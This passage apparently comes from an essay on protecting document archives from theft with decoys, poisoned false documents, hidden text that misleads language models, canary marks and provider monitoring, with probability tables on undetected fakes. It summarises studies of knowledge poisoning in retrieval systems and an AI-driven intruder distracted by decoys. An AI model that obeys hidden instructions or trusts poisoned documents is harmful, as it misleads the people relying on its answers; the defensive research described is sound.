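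Automatic filters let through many isolated fakes as well. In *CamoDocs* (2026), false documents disguised as ordinary ones misled a small language model in 60 per cent of attempts, averaged over seven defences. The best defence cut this to 29 per cent. A stronger model might do better. People who run search systems are also developing better checks. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha) splits a complicated question into steps and looks for inconsistencies at each one. A thief could use the same method on a doctored graph.

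Owners can also alter documents in ways that affect a language model but not human readers. *DoPE* (2026) describes exam papers that look normal to students but contain hidden changes that mislead an AI system. Similar changes to a company's documents would also interfere with its own AI tools, and thieves can look for them. *PhantomLint* (2025) introduced a program that finds instructions hidden from human readers, with very few false alarms.

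### A conclusion that rests on ten documents

Even a small share of undetected fakes matters when an answer depends on many documents. Suppose that 5 per cent of the documents a thief trusts are false, and that a conclusion about how to cast the turbine blade rests on ten of them. If the fakes are scattered at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is false is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

| Documents behind the conclusion | 1% fakes | 5% fakes | 10% fakes |
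|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |

Screening reduces the risk of relying on fakes, but it also removes genuine documents. Suppose an archive of 100,000 documents contains 5,000 fakes, and a model catches 80 per cent of the fakes but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the genuine documents. Only 1,000 fakes remain, and the chance that a conclusion based on ten documents relies on at least one fake falls to about 10 per cent. But the model also rejects 4,750 genuine documents. If the engineers need all five documents that explain the casting process, there is a 23 per cent chance that the model has rejected at least one.

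A false document among the ten doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, because it may concern a minor detail or other files may correct it. If three documents give the casting temperature and the engineers accept the figure that at least two of them share, scattered fakes would lead them to accept a false figure less than 1 per cent of the time. An owner who knows this will falsify all three in the same way, which takes more work.

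### Dividing the archive

Keeping related files in separate systems can make a stolen archive harder to analyse without the use of false documents. If the AI company that tested 400 training changes had done this, a thief with only the planning document would have had an inaccurate list of the changes in the large run. A similar separation limited the 2023 theft from OpenAI's employee forum.

If an archive is split into three parts and a thief has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into each, the chance of getting all three is 12.5 per cent if the break-ins are independent, but often they won't be. If one administrator's password opens all three systems, the chance is back to 50 per cent. A patient thief can also keep the first part and return for the others, and employees weaken the division whenever they email a report to a colleague in another department.

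Dividing an archive makes work harder for honest users because it removes the connections that make the archive useful. The company's researchers and their agents need the logs and messages together to find out why a change worked. If 100 researchers each need a file from another system once a week, and each request takes someone half an hour to approve, approvals take 50 hours a week. A company that wants a language model to search all its records has a strong incentive to put the parts back together.

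### Alarms and watchful providers

Some decoys are meant to raise an alarm. A file called "passwords.txt" that nobody needs for work will mostly attract intruders, so security staff can treat any access to it as a warning. Other files try to contact the owner's server when someone opens them outside the company. Early warning is valuable because a theft can go unnoticed for longer than an AI company's six-month lead would last. Abdibayev and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Symantec that victims took 312 days on average to discover a break-in through a previously unknown flaw.

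Decoys can also waste an AI intruder's time while it is still in the network. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten attempts on an undefended network. It failed in all ten attempts against each of three arrangements of decoys, and directed about 90 per cent of its commands at the decoys. Newer models may be harder to distract.

Files that contact their owner's server when opened are much less useful once the thief starts the analysis. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that they fail if the computer is offline or if software has removed their active content, as typically happens before a language model receives a document. The paper proposes hiding a mark in the wording instead, so that an AI company can recognise a protected document when somebody submits it.

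One way to mark a document is to have a language model write or rephrase it so that its word choices follow a secret pattern. The AI company needs the identical model to detect the pattern. A translation would probably destroy the mark, and a table of measurements has few words to hide one in. An engineer who asks an AI assistant about their own report would also trigger an alert, unless the AI company knew who was allowed to have the file.

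AI companies can watch for suspicious behaviour even when the files carry no marks, which is how Anthropic caught groups that were sorting stolen files with its models. They can then close the accounts and warn the victims. A thief's questions also show what the thief's customers are trying to build, so they could give a victim something like the list that Vetrov gave the CIA.

None of this works against a thief who runs an open-weight model on private computers. Wang and colleagues designed AURA for this situation, because false entries still mislead a thief whom nobody can observe. Monitoring may still push the thief towards a weaker model, for example from Gemini 3 Flash to the open-weight GLM-5.2. If each model's score for citing the main sentence in a long text were its independent chance of finding each of the five documents on casting the blade, this switch would reduce the chance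 of finding all five from 98 to 30 per cent.
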